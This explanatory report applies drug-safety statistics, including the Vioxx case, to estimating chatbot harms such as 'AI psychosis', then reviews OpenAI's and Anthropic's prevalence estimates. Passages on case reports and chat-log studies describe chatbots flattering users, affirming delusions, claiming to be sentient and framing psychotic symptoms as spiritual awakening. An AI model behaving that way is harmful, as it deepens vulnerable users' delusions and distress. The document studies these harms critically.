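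The two ratios are close when the event makes up a small share of the reports. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 6.3 to 16.5 for the odds ratio. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*, which examines later uses of the diet drug fenfluramine, gives typical criteria for an alert: at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. The example easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared of about 135.

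Ratios become erratic when the counts are small. If chance alone would produce 0.05 reports of some drug and event together, a single report is 20 times the expected number. So are 100 reports where chance would produce 5, but they are much better evidence. Software that screens hundreds of thousands of pairs will find many like the first. Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by pulling each ratio towards a typical value for the database, and it pulls harder when there is less data. A simple version adds one half to both the observed and the expected number:

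(1 + 0.5) / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 2.7

(100 + 0.5) / (5 + 0.5) ≈ 18.3

Many analysts then use a cautious figure from the low end of the range of plausible ratios, such as the EB05. The true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding the EB05, and an EB05 of 2 or more usually counts as a signal. The EB05 comes from a Bayesian method, and *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* warns that such methods produce fewer false alarms but may delay the detection of a real signal.

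Shrinkage corrects for chance, including the false alarms that come from checking so many pairs, but not for people's reasons for reporting. Suppose newspapers cover the product in the example, and 40 people who had already suffered the event now report it. The product now has 60 such reports out of 1,040, and its proportional reporting ratio rises from 10 to about 29, although it has harmed nobody new. The shrunken ratio also more than doubles, from about 7 to 16. Publicity about a different side effect could lower the ratio. If 1,000 people reported nausea instead, the proportional reporting ratio would fall from 10 to 5.

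### Why the ratio is not a rate

A proportional reporting ratio of 10 does not mean that users of the product are ten times as likely to suffer the event. Suppose *n* people use the product, a fraction *r* of them have the event, and reporters send in a fraction *q* of those cases. Let *R* be the average number of other events per user, and *Q* the fraction of those that reporters send in. The event's share of the product's reports is then

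*nrq* / (*nrq* + *nRQ*) = *rq* / (*rq* + *RQ*)

The number of users cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio would be the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. It cannot be used to calculate incidence, which requires the number of users. Studies such as *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* therefore treat these ratios as a reason for further research, not as estimates of risk.

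The formula also shows why the method can work when most cases go unreported. If people reported every kind of event equally often, *q* and *Q* would cancel too, but in practice people report what they find suspicious.

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The 20 reports in the example would represent about 330 cases at 94%, about 110 at 82%, and 1,000 at 98%.

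Severity increases reporting less than one might expect. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share of cases that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. The national reporting programme had received reports of 4% of them.

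Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, yet the four hospitals that Weber and colleagues studied had sent in an average of 18 reports a year. The researchers used diagnosis codes to select 814 admissions for review and concluded that drugs had probably caused 200 of them. From these they estimated that the four hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year. Part of the gap may reflect a broad definition of side effects, because more than a quarter of the 200 were acute poisonings, including by sedatives and opioids, which many doctors may not count as side effects. The time needed to file a report was a modest obstacle, since collecting and sending the details took a median of eight minutes per case.

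### How often the alerts are right

Researchers test a signal-detection method by running it on old reports and checking whether it picks out reactions that regulators later accepted. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, say that current methods produce many false alerts, and that a lack of good reference sets has made better methods hard to develop. Tests can also mislead if they use reports made after a regulator confirmed a reaction, because more people report it once it is confirmed. The method can then seem to have discovered a reaction that was already known.

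Kefala and colleagues therefore used a language model to extract the side effects from 17,763 dated versions of European product information. Their dataset of active products has 110,823 drug-reaction pairs. About three-quarters of the listed reactions were already known when the product went on sale, which leaves about a quarter that a reporting system could have helped to find.

*Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) used dates in a similar way. It tested a new method on FDA reports from 2015 to 2019 and counted reactions as correct if they were added to US labels afterwards. It treated every event outside those reactions' medical groups as a negative example, even if an older label already listed it. A method could therefore be penalized for detecting a known reaction, or a real one that no regulator had yet accepted.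 In a similar test on data from 2000, an alert linking Vioxx to heart attacks would have counted as correct only because the label later changed.

Even a fairly accurate method would produce many false alerts, because so few drug-event pairs are true reactions. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are true reactions, and a method finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would produce 800 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones, so investigators would have to check about seven alerts for each true reaction they found.

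### Vioxx in the trials

Rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller less likely than older drugs to damage the stomach. More than 80 million people had taken it by the time its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

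The first strong evidence of harm came from the VIGOR trial. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that the trial followed 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis for a median of nine months. Half took rofecoxib and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. The rofecoxib group had 20 heart attacks and the naproxen group had 4, a relative risk of 5.0 (95% interval 1.7 to 20.1).

The trial's report appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) wrote that the report had left out three of the 20 heart attacks, and that at least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Without the three, the relative risk of heart attack was 4.25. The omission also supported a misleading conclusion that the risk differed for patients who had a medical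 reason to take aspirin.

The missing cases probably mattered less than the choice of comparison. The published report presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen, and the trial could not rule that out because it had no placebo group. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks.

A second trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, so it had a placebo group. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 people, half of whom took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day. The investigators stopped the trial about two months early, on 30 September 2004. By then, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clot-related event, a relative risk of 1.92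 (1.19 to 3.11).

| Trial | Comparison | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks in comparison group | Rates per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Naproxen | 20 | 4 | 7.4 and 1.5 |
| APPROVe | Placebo | 21 | 9 | 6.9 and 2.7 |

Bresalier and colleagues thought the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured people who took the drug briefly. But *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, included follow-up after treatment ended and found that the relative risk had not changed much over time. The data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

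Milder harm was visible sooner. In APPROVe, blood pressure differed between the groups from early in the trial until the end. High blood pressure led 25 people to stop taking rofecoxib and 7 to stop taking placebo. Heart failure and fluid on the lungs also became more common on rofecoxib after about five months. A measurable change in many patients could have prompted questions about rarer and graver harm, whereas people hope to use rare severe cases to forecast wider harm.

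### Why doctors did not notice

The APPROVe figures imply about one extra heart attack for every 240 person-years of treatment. A doctor with 50 similar patients on rofecoxib would see about one heart attack every three years, instead of one every seven without the drug. No doctor could detect that difference from memory, and the patients' age or arthritis would seem to explain each case. *The Tell-Tale Heart* says a clinician in the early 2000s would have been "very unlikely" to connect a heart attack with rofecoxib and report it.

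According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018), the WHO's global database contained no report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as a suspected cause until the last quarter of 2003. The EB05 first passed 2 in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal, and climbed to 48 in 2006 as more reports arrived. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. Patadia and colleagues suspect that publicity, official confirmation of the risk and encouragement from lawyers all contributed to the late reporting.

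The database may have held earlier reports that Patadia and colleagues missed, because they searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms but left out plain "myocardial infarction". Maciejewski and colleagues found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of rofecoxib reports in the FDA's database from 1999 onwards. However, they seem to have arranged reports by the date of the event, so some of the early cases may have reached the FDA years later. They also found that lawyers' reports grew substantially after the VIGOR results, while doctors' reports stayed level. Publicity prompted the lawyers' reports, but the danger they described was real. A surge in reports after news coverage is therefore not evidence that a product is safe or that harm is increasing.

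Medical records could have helped because they include heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues also examined European databases covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate in these data was 4.5 times as high during rofecoxib use as at other times, though the figure later settled at around 2. Their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and obtaining the data at the time might have taken up to a year.

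Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to examine how soon the risk would have shown up. They compared patients' use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. A clear association appeared within two years of the drug's launch. This design cancels out lasting differences between people, such as smoking habits, but it exaggerates the risk when use of a drug is growing, as it usually is with a new drug. A more conventional comparison with other rofecoxib users took three years to show an association and estimated only an 18% increase in risk over the whole period.

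The total toll is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide, calculated by applying the excess in APPROVe to 80 million users. Participants in that trial took the drug for an average of 2.4 years, and many ordinary patients must have taken it for much less time. In the British data, people who had used it continuously for three months or less had no clear increase in risk.

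Vioxx shows that severe harm can go unnoticed if it is also common. Hospitals recorded the heart attacks, but no single case pointed to the drug. A lack of striking reports is good evidence against an unusual harm, such as a rare form of liver failure, if doctors are alert to it and report it. But for a harm that many people suffer anyway, we would expect few striking reports whether or not the product was safe.

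### Applying this to chatbots

A psychiatrist is likely to notice psychosis in which a patient's delusions revolve around a chatbot, but might miss a modest rise in depression or suicide among users, because both are common without chatbots. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, and reports could make that distress look like an effect of using it, as with the diabetes drug. After a well-publicised death or lawsuit, a rise in reports could consist largely of older cases, as it did with Vioxx.

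The remedy that might have worked for Vioxx is harder to apply to chatbots. A patient's medical record shows which drugs a doctor prescribed and when, but it rarely shows which chatbot the patient used or for how long. The company's logs contain the conversations, but not whether the user later went to hospital. Researchers would have to link the two, which raises privacy problems, before they could calculate rates as Patadia and colleagues did.

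A tablet of rofecoxib was also the same product in 2004 as in 1999, whereas companies change their chatbots constantly, sometimes without changing the name. Drug databases have a milder version of this problem. Maciejewski and colleagues found 378 names for the antidepressant fluoxetine. The name Prozac alone had four reports of sexual dysfunction, a well-known side effect, and no significant association with it. Combining all the names gave 87 reports and a clear association. If 20 reports about a chatbot were spread evenly over ten versions, each version would have two, below the usual minimum of three for an alert. Combining the versions would bring the total above the minimum but could hide one harmful update among several harmless ones.

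It is also unclear what to compare a chatbot with. Drug databases contain thousands of unrelated products, so a reaction to one stands out. In a database that covered only chatbots, a harm that they all caused equally would give each a ratio of 1. Adding search engines or social media would help only if people were as inclined to report harms from those as from chatbots. A trial that compared two chatbots could have the same problem as VIGOR, because a difference between them might mean that one was harmful or that the other was beneficial. To tell which, researchers would need a third group that used neither.

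## Psychosis linked to chatbots: from case reports to a rate

In 2023, before most of the known cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that conversations with generative AI might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard reasoned, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, that the exchanges feel realistic and that few people understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoia. Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, then wrote to Østergaard about such episodes, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and Østergaard asked clinicians to publish case reports.

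### The cases of 2025

Most of the early reports came through the press. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites newspaper stories about ChatGPT users who had developed delusions, and seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 with allegations ranging from dependency to suicide. Some clinicians also counted cases among their own patients. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, counted a dozen in 2025 who were ill enough to need hospital care and in whose psychosis AI had played a significant role, according to Briefly's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who saw seven such patients in a year, and a forensic psychiatrist in California who thought chatbots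 had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had evaluated. All 30 faced charges for violent felonies, so that proportion is of almost no use for estimating the rate among chatbot users in general.

The published case reports give more detail, and usually more than one possible cause. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had worked on language models. She was also sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics, then relapsed after stopping them, restarting the stimulants and returning to the chatbot. The relapse would have been fairly good evidence that the chatbot contributed if only her chatbot use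 had changed.

Drugs complicate other cases too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who was using a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot treated his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also describes a patient whose psychosis involved both AI and drugs.

Case reports like these can show that something is worth studying, and most claim no more. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) also makes no causal claim. Formal research was slow to follow. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

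### Counting through acquaintances

In 2025, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made an early attempt to estimate the rate of AI psychosis. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a survey of his readers. He did not tell them its subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. The main question was whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

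A survey that asked people only about themselves would need an enormous sample to find a condition this rare, and someone in the middle of a psychosis might not answer or might not recognise it. Asking about acquaintances gets around both problems, because each respondent stands in for many people. Alexander assumed that family and co-workers added 50 people to the 100 friends. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases, so

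77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly incidence because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. If some of the cases dated back to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the yearly rate would be lower. The denominator also includes people who never use chatbots, so the rate among users is higher than the estimate.

The assumed 150 contacts is a weak point, so Alexander checked it by asking about two things whose frequency is known. The answers implied that 0.3% of respondents' contacts had an identical twin (the true figure is 0.4%) and that 1.2% were called Michael (1.3% in the United States). So 150 was about right, at least for facts that people reliably know about their friends.

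Unlike a first name, psychosis can be hidden, which would make the estimate too low. Respondents may also see psychosis where a psychiatrist would not, and because the condition is rare, even a few such mistakes would greatly inflate the estimate. If respondents wrongly applied the label to one contact in 10,000, that alone would produce about 62 of the 77 cases. The same error rate would add only 0.01 percentage points to the share of Michaels, so the checks could not have revealed it.

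The case descriptions suggest that the label covered several different things. Alexander could classify 66 of the cases. Six did not seem psychotic, for example because the friend was treating an AI as a romantic partner. The other 60 divided as follows.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness diagnosed before the AI use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
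| No known risk factor; odd new beliefs, but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last row fits the most alarming scenario, in which a chatbot causes psychosis in a healthy person. That row contains a tenth of the classified cases, so Alexander divided the loose estimate by ten to get a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. Chance alone makes that figure uncertain. By the Poisson calculation used earlier for polio, six cases among 623,400 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000.

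The word "strict" is also misleading if the question is how much harm chatbots do. The strict estimate leaves out everyone with an earlier psychosis, who may be the people a chatbot is most likely to harm. The loose estimate includes them, along with any who would have relapsed anyway. Alexander offered the numbers as order-of-magnitude guesses for lack of anything better, and they are reasonable as such.

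A rate near the strict estimate would help explain why psychiatrists disagree about whether the problem exists. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a large Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories but did not see one. The psychiatrist in University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* had heard of such cases but had not treated one. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, a metropolitan area of five million people would have about 50 new cases each year, spread over many hospitals and clinics, so one psychiatrist could easily see several while another saw none. But delusions about a chatbot are striking enough for doctors to notice if they come up, so Torous's experience is evidence that severe cases are not common.

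### Two searches of medical records

Østergaard and two colleagues studied hospital records, which rely on the judgement of clinicians rather than friends. The records covered 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found the words in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read those notes separately, settled their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

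According to Fortune (2026), Østergaard said the findings support the group's hypothesis. The support is weak, because nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

The American study is larger and looked only at psychosis. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched Vanderbilt's records for AI-related words and kept the patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their symptoms. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

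The 28 cases came from 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026, a rate of 0.013%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and had become the focus of the delusion in 21%. The raters thought it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, according to Lishchuk's Russian news report on the study, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026).

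Of these patients, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the harmless users and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. A first episode can begin well before the person sees a doctor, so this is consistent with the finding that chatbots mostly amplified existing symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in this early phase are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, some of them turn to chatbots because they are becoming psychotic. According to the scoping review, people in a first episode already often put such questions to search engines. Doctors may also look harder for a trigger when a patient is in a first episode, and so be more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer.

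| Source of the count | Cases | Denominator | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance survey, loose definition | 77 | 623,400 contacts | 1 in 8,100 |
| Acquaintance survey, strict definition | 6 | 623,400 contacts | 1 in 104,000 |
| Danish records, any possible harm | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 1 in 1,400 |
| Danish records, delusions | 11 | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 1 in 4,900 |
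| Vanderbilt records | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | 1 in 7,700 |

The survey's loose estimate and the Vanderbilt proportion are similar only by coincidence, because the first covers ordinary people over roughly a year and the second covers people in mental health care over more than three years. The Danish figures allow a fairer comparison, because the region's psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million inhabitants. Eleven patients had delusions in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, or about one per 320,000 inhabitants a year. That rate is about a third of Alexander's strict estimate and a fortieth of his loose one.

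### How unasked questions lower the count

Part of that gap must come from cases that never reached the notes. PsyPost points out that doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find only patients who happened to mention one. The doctor also had to record it in words that the search would catch.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that chatbot use comes up with 40% of the affected patients, that doctors record it half of the time, and that the search finds 80% of those notes. The researchers would then count

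0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

of the cases, and Vanderbilt's 28 patients would stand for 175. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In Healthcare in Europe, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but the records cannot show how big the iceberg is. Østergaard also thinks that part of the increase over time reflects growing awareness among staff, so a rising count need not mean that psychosis linked to chatbots is becoming more common.

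Harmless use must be missing from the notes even more often, since a psychiatrist has little reason to record that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Of the 45 Vanderbilt patients with both psychosis and recorded chatbot use, the raters put 28 (62%) in the AI psychosis group. That figure must therefore overstate the share of chatbot users with psychosis who are harmed by chatbots.

A hospital could fix much of this cheaply by asking every new psychiatric patient, with or without psychosis, the same few questions about chatbot use. The Michigan psychiatrist has started asking patients already in psychosis care. Asking everyone would show how much chatbot use differs between patients with and without psychosis, but not whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first.

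### The psychoses that would have happened anyway

Psychosis is not especially rare. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they became ill at that rate, then

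1,200,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 319,000

of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect at all. That is about 6,100 people a week.

The interval around the pooled rate gives a range of 264,000 to 380,000 for the estimate of 319,000, and the real uncertainty is wider. Almost 80% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found came from Europe, their results differed greatly, and studies based on population registers found much higher rates than those that counted people arriving at clinics. The estimate also leaves out teenagers and pensioners, some of whom use chatbots. None of this changes the order of magnitude. Hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users would become psychotic each year by coincidence. If one in a hundred of them had been having long, strange conversations with it beforehand, there would be about 3,200 alarming stories a year with no causal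 link.

A single case, however vivid, is therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. If Alexander's strict estimate is correct and chatbots caused all of those cases, they would add 1 case per 100,000 people to the 26.6 that would occur anyway. With nothing else known about a user who became psychotic, the chance that a chatbot had caused it would then be 1 in 27.6, or less than 4%.

An effect of that size would also be very hard to see in health statistics. By the same conventions as the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting a rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000 would require following about 42 million people in each of two groups for a year. Yet among 1.2 billion users, that rise would mean 12,000 additional cases of psychosis a year.

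Counting new disorders would also miss cases in which a chatbot makes an existing psychosis more severe, longer or more dangerous, which the Vanderbilt raters thought was the usual problem. To detect this harm, researchers would have to compare how ill people became, for example by the length of their hospital stays.

### What timing, content and transcripts add

Those who think chatbots contribute to psychosis can reply that doctors know much more about these patients than that they used a chatbot. For example, some became ill very fast. An article for physicians that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted contrasts symptoms that intensify within days with the usual lead-up to psychosis of about 22 months. This speed suggests that chatbots may have contributed, but families often notice only the last part of a long decline, and psychosis brought on by mania or drugs can also develop within days.

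The dates of the Vanderbilt cases also support this. Twenty-four of the 28 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have. But by then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of AI psychosis, so the count would probably have risen even with a less sycophantic model.

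The theme of a delusion shows where its material came from, but not why the person became deluded. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* identifies four recurring AI-specific themes in the published cases, and a man who believes he has awakened a conscious being inside ChatGPT could hardly have believed it without ChatGPT. But delusions have always borrowed from the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* treats chatbots as a recent addition to a long series. At Vanderbilt, as many patients had delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use as had AI psychosis.

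Transcripts are the best of the three, because they can show what the chatbot contributed and when. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and checked a sample by hand. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Most of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a conscious version of one of the characters. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

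The logs strongly suggest that these chatbots played an active part, but it is harder to tell whether they changed the outcome. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group. Their definition of sycophancy also included summarising what the user had just said, as any good listener does, and this accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages. An ordinary user's chats with the same model might have scored nearly as high for sycophancy. GPT-4o produced 81% of the chats, but that could simply reflect what people were using at the time, and the researchers could not identify the model for nine of the participants.

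The order of messages is more informative, though it suggests that influence runs both ways. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The chatbot often followed the user's lead, which fits Alexander's picture of a user and a chatbot repeating an odd idea to each other with growing confidence. A friend would usually break the loop by disagreeing or changing the subject.

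How much a transcript should change anyone's mind depends on a comparison that nobody has made. Suppose that a certain pattern, such as a chatbot repeatedly talking a doubtful user back into a delusion, is 20 times as common in psychoses that chatbots cause as in those that would have occurred anyway. Starting from the odds of 1 to 26.6 above, the odds that the chatbot was responsible become

(1 / 26.6) × 20 ≈ 0.75

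which is a probability of about 43%. If the pattern were only twice as common, the probability would be 7%. To find out which figure is closer, researchers would need logs from people who became psychotic for clearly unrelated reasons and happened to use chatbots. Psychiatrists in San Francisco plan to study patients' chat logs with colleagues at Stanford, according to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, and such a study could supply some of them.

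### A susceptible subgroup, a continuum or both

The clinical evidence best fits the idea that some people are especially susceptible, at least for severe cases. In Alexander's survey, 38 of the 60 people had an earlier psychotic illness or an obvious risk factor. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 media reports and suggested that chatbots may encourage delusions only in people who are already vulnerable, according to Campfyre's *First major study on ‘AI psychosis’ suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) likewise propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that users' vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors.

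But the subgroup may not be small or easy to recognise in advance. Drug use, trauma and an interest in conspiracy theories are common, and people tend to remember earlier signs of trouble once a friend has become psychotic. Most of the Vanderbilt patients were in a first episode, so a warning aimed at people with a diagnosed psychotic illness would have missed them. As with Rose's smokers, the patients' vulnerability does not show that other users are unaffected.

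There are also some signs of a continuum. The 16 people in the survey who had picked up odd beliefs but otherwise remained mostly normal are the kind of milder case a continuum would produce. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes less obvious harms, including compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people, as well as "spiritual awakening" experiences that doctors do not class as illness. Alexander gives the example of a relative who had an unorthodox theory of evolution before chatbots existed and has gone back to working on it now that a chatbot makes the research easier. The relative is happily married and perfectly functional. It is not clear that this is a harm at all, which will make the milder cases hard to count.

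Both could be true if delusions reinforce themselves in some people. Alexander compares this to mania. Most people who miss a night's sleep are more tired the next day, but a few become less tired, sleep even less, and spiral into a manic episode. A chatbot might similarly make many users a little surer of their odd ideas, while only those prone to spiralling become psychotic. This is speculative, but it fits the evidence better than either a uniform shift or the idea that chatbots are harmless to everyone outside a small group of patients.

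The survey does not yield a usable severity ratio. It found 16 people with odd new beliefs for every 6 who became fully psychotic without known risk factors, or fewer than three to one, whereas the uniform shift in the first section gave 49 to one. But Alexander asked about "AI psychosis", so respondents had little reason to mention a friend who had become a bit more opinionated. Hospital records are even less useful for counting milder cases, because people who grow too sure of a pet theory seldom see a psychiatrist about it.

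## Company counts of distress and distorted belief in chat logs

Chatbot companies hold their users' conversations and know how many users they have, so in principle they could count the milder cases that hospital records miss. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. Researchers at Anthropic have estimated how often conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could distort what people believe or do.

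### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives its estimates as percentages of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week. The head counts below come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which applied those percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages |
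|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, asking outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and looking for matches in real conversations. It did not publish the number of conversations it examined or the error rate of its detection system. It called the figures an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its methods improved. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical companion, reports how well its models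 responded to difficult test cases, which does not help in judging the prevalence estimates.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. A man who was already manic when he opened the app counts the same as one whose mania began during a long conversation with it. Platformer cites a survey figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week even without a chatbot. The weekly count of 560,000 includes people who have been ill for years, so it cannot be compared with the roughly 319,000 new psychotic disorders that ChatGPT's users would develop each year by coincidence.

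OpenAI was in a good position to learn more about whether its model's responses contributed to users' symptoms, because a model update in October 2025 had, by its estimate, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in the three areas. If those responses had been creating or prolonging symptoms, the share of users showing signs of them should have fallen afterwards. A fall would not have proved that the responses were a cause, since other things were changing too, but it would have been better evidence than a single week's percentage. Platformer hoped for updated data of this kind within six months or a year.

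OpenAI had apparently published no new figures on the prevalence of distress or distorted belief among its users by early December 2026. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new safety features. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, gives test results for spotting risk that builds up over several conversations. Neither includes new prevalence figures. In October the company released its first report on teenage users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report put average use at under 15 minutes a day and the share of teenagers who chat for more than three hours at a stretch at under 2%. Time spent is a poor substitute for a count of distress, particularly as the users of most concern may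 be within that 2%.

### How Anthropic's researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

The Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, is far more open about its methods. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied what they call disempowerment, which occurs when an AI leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person believed beforehand or did afterwards, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential for these outcomes.

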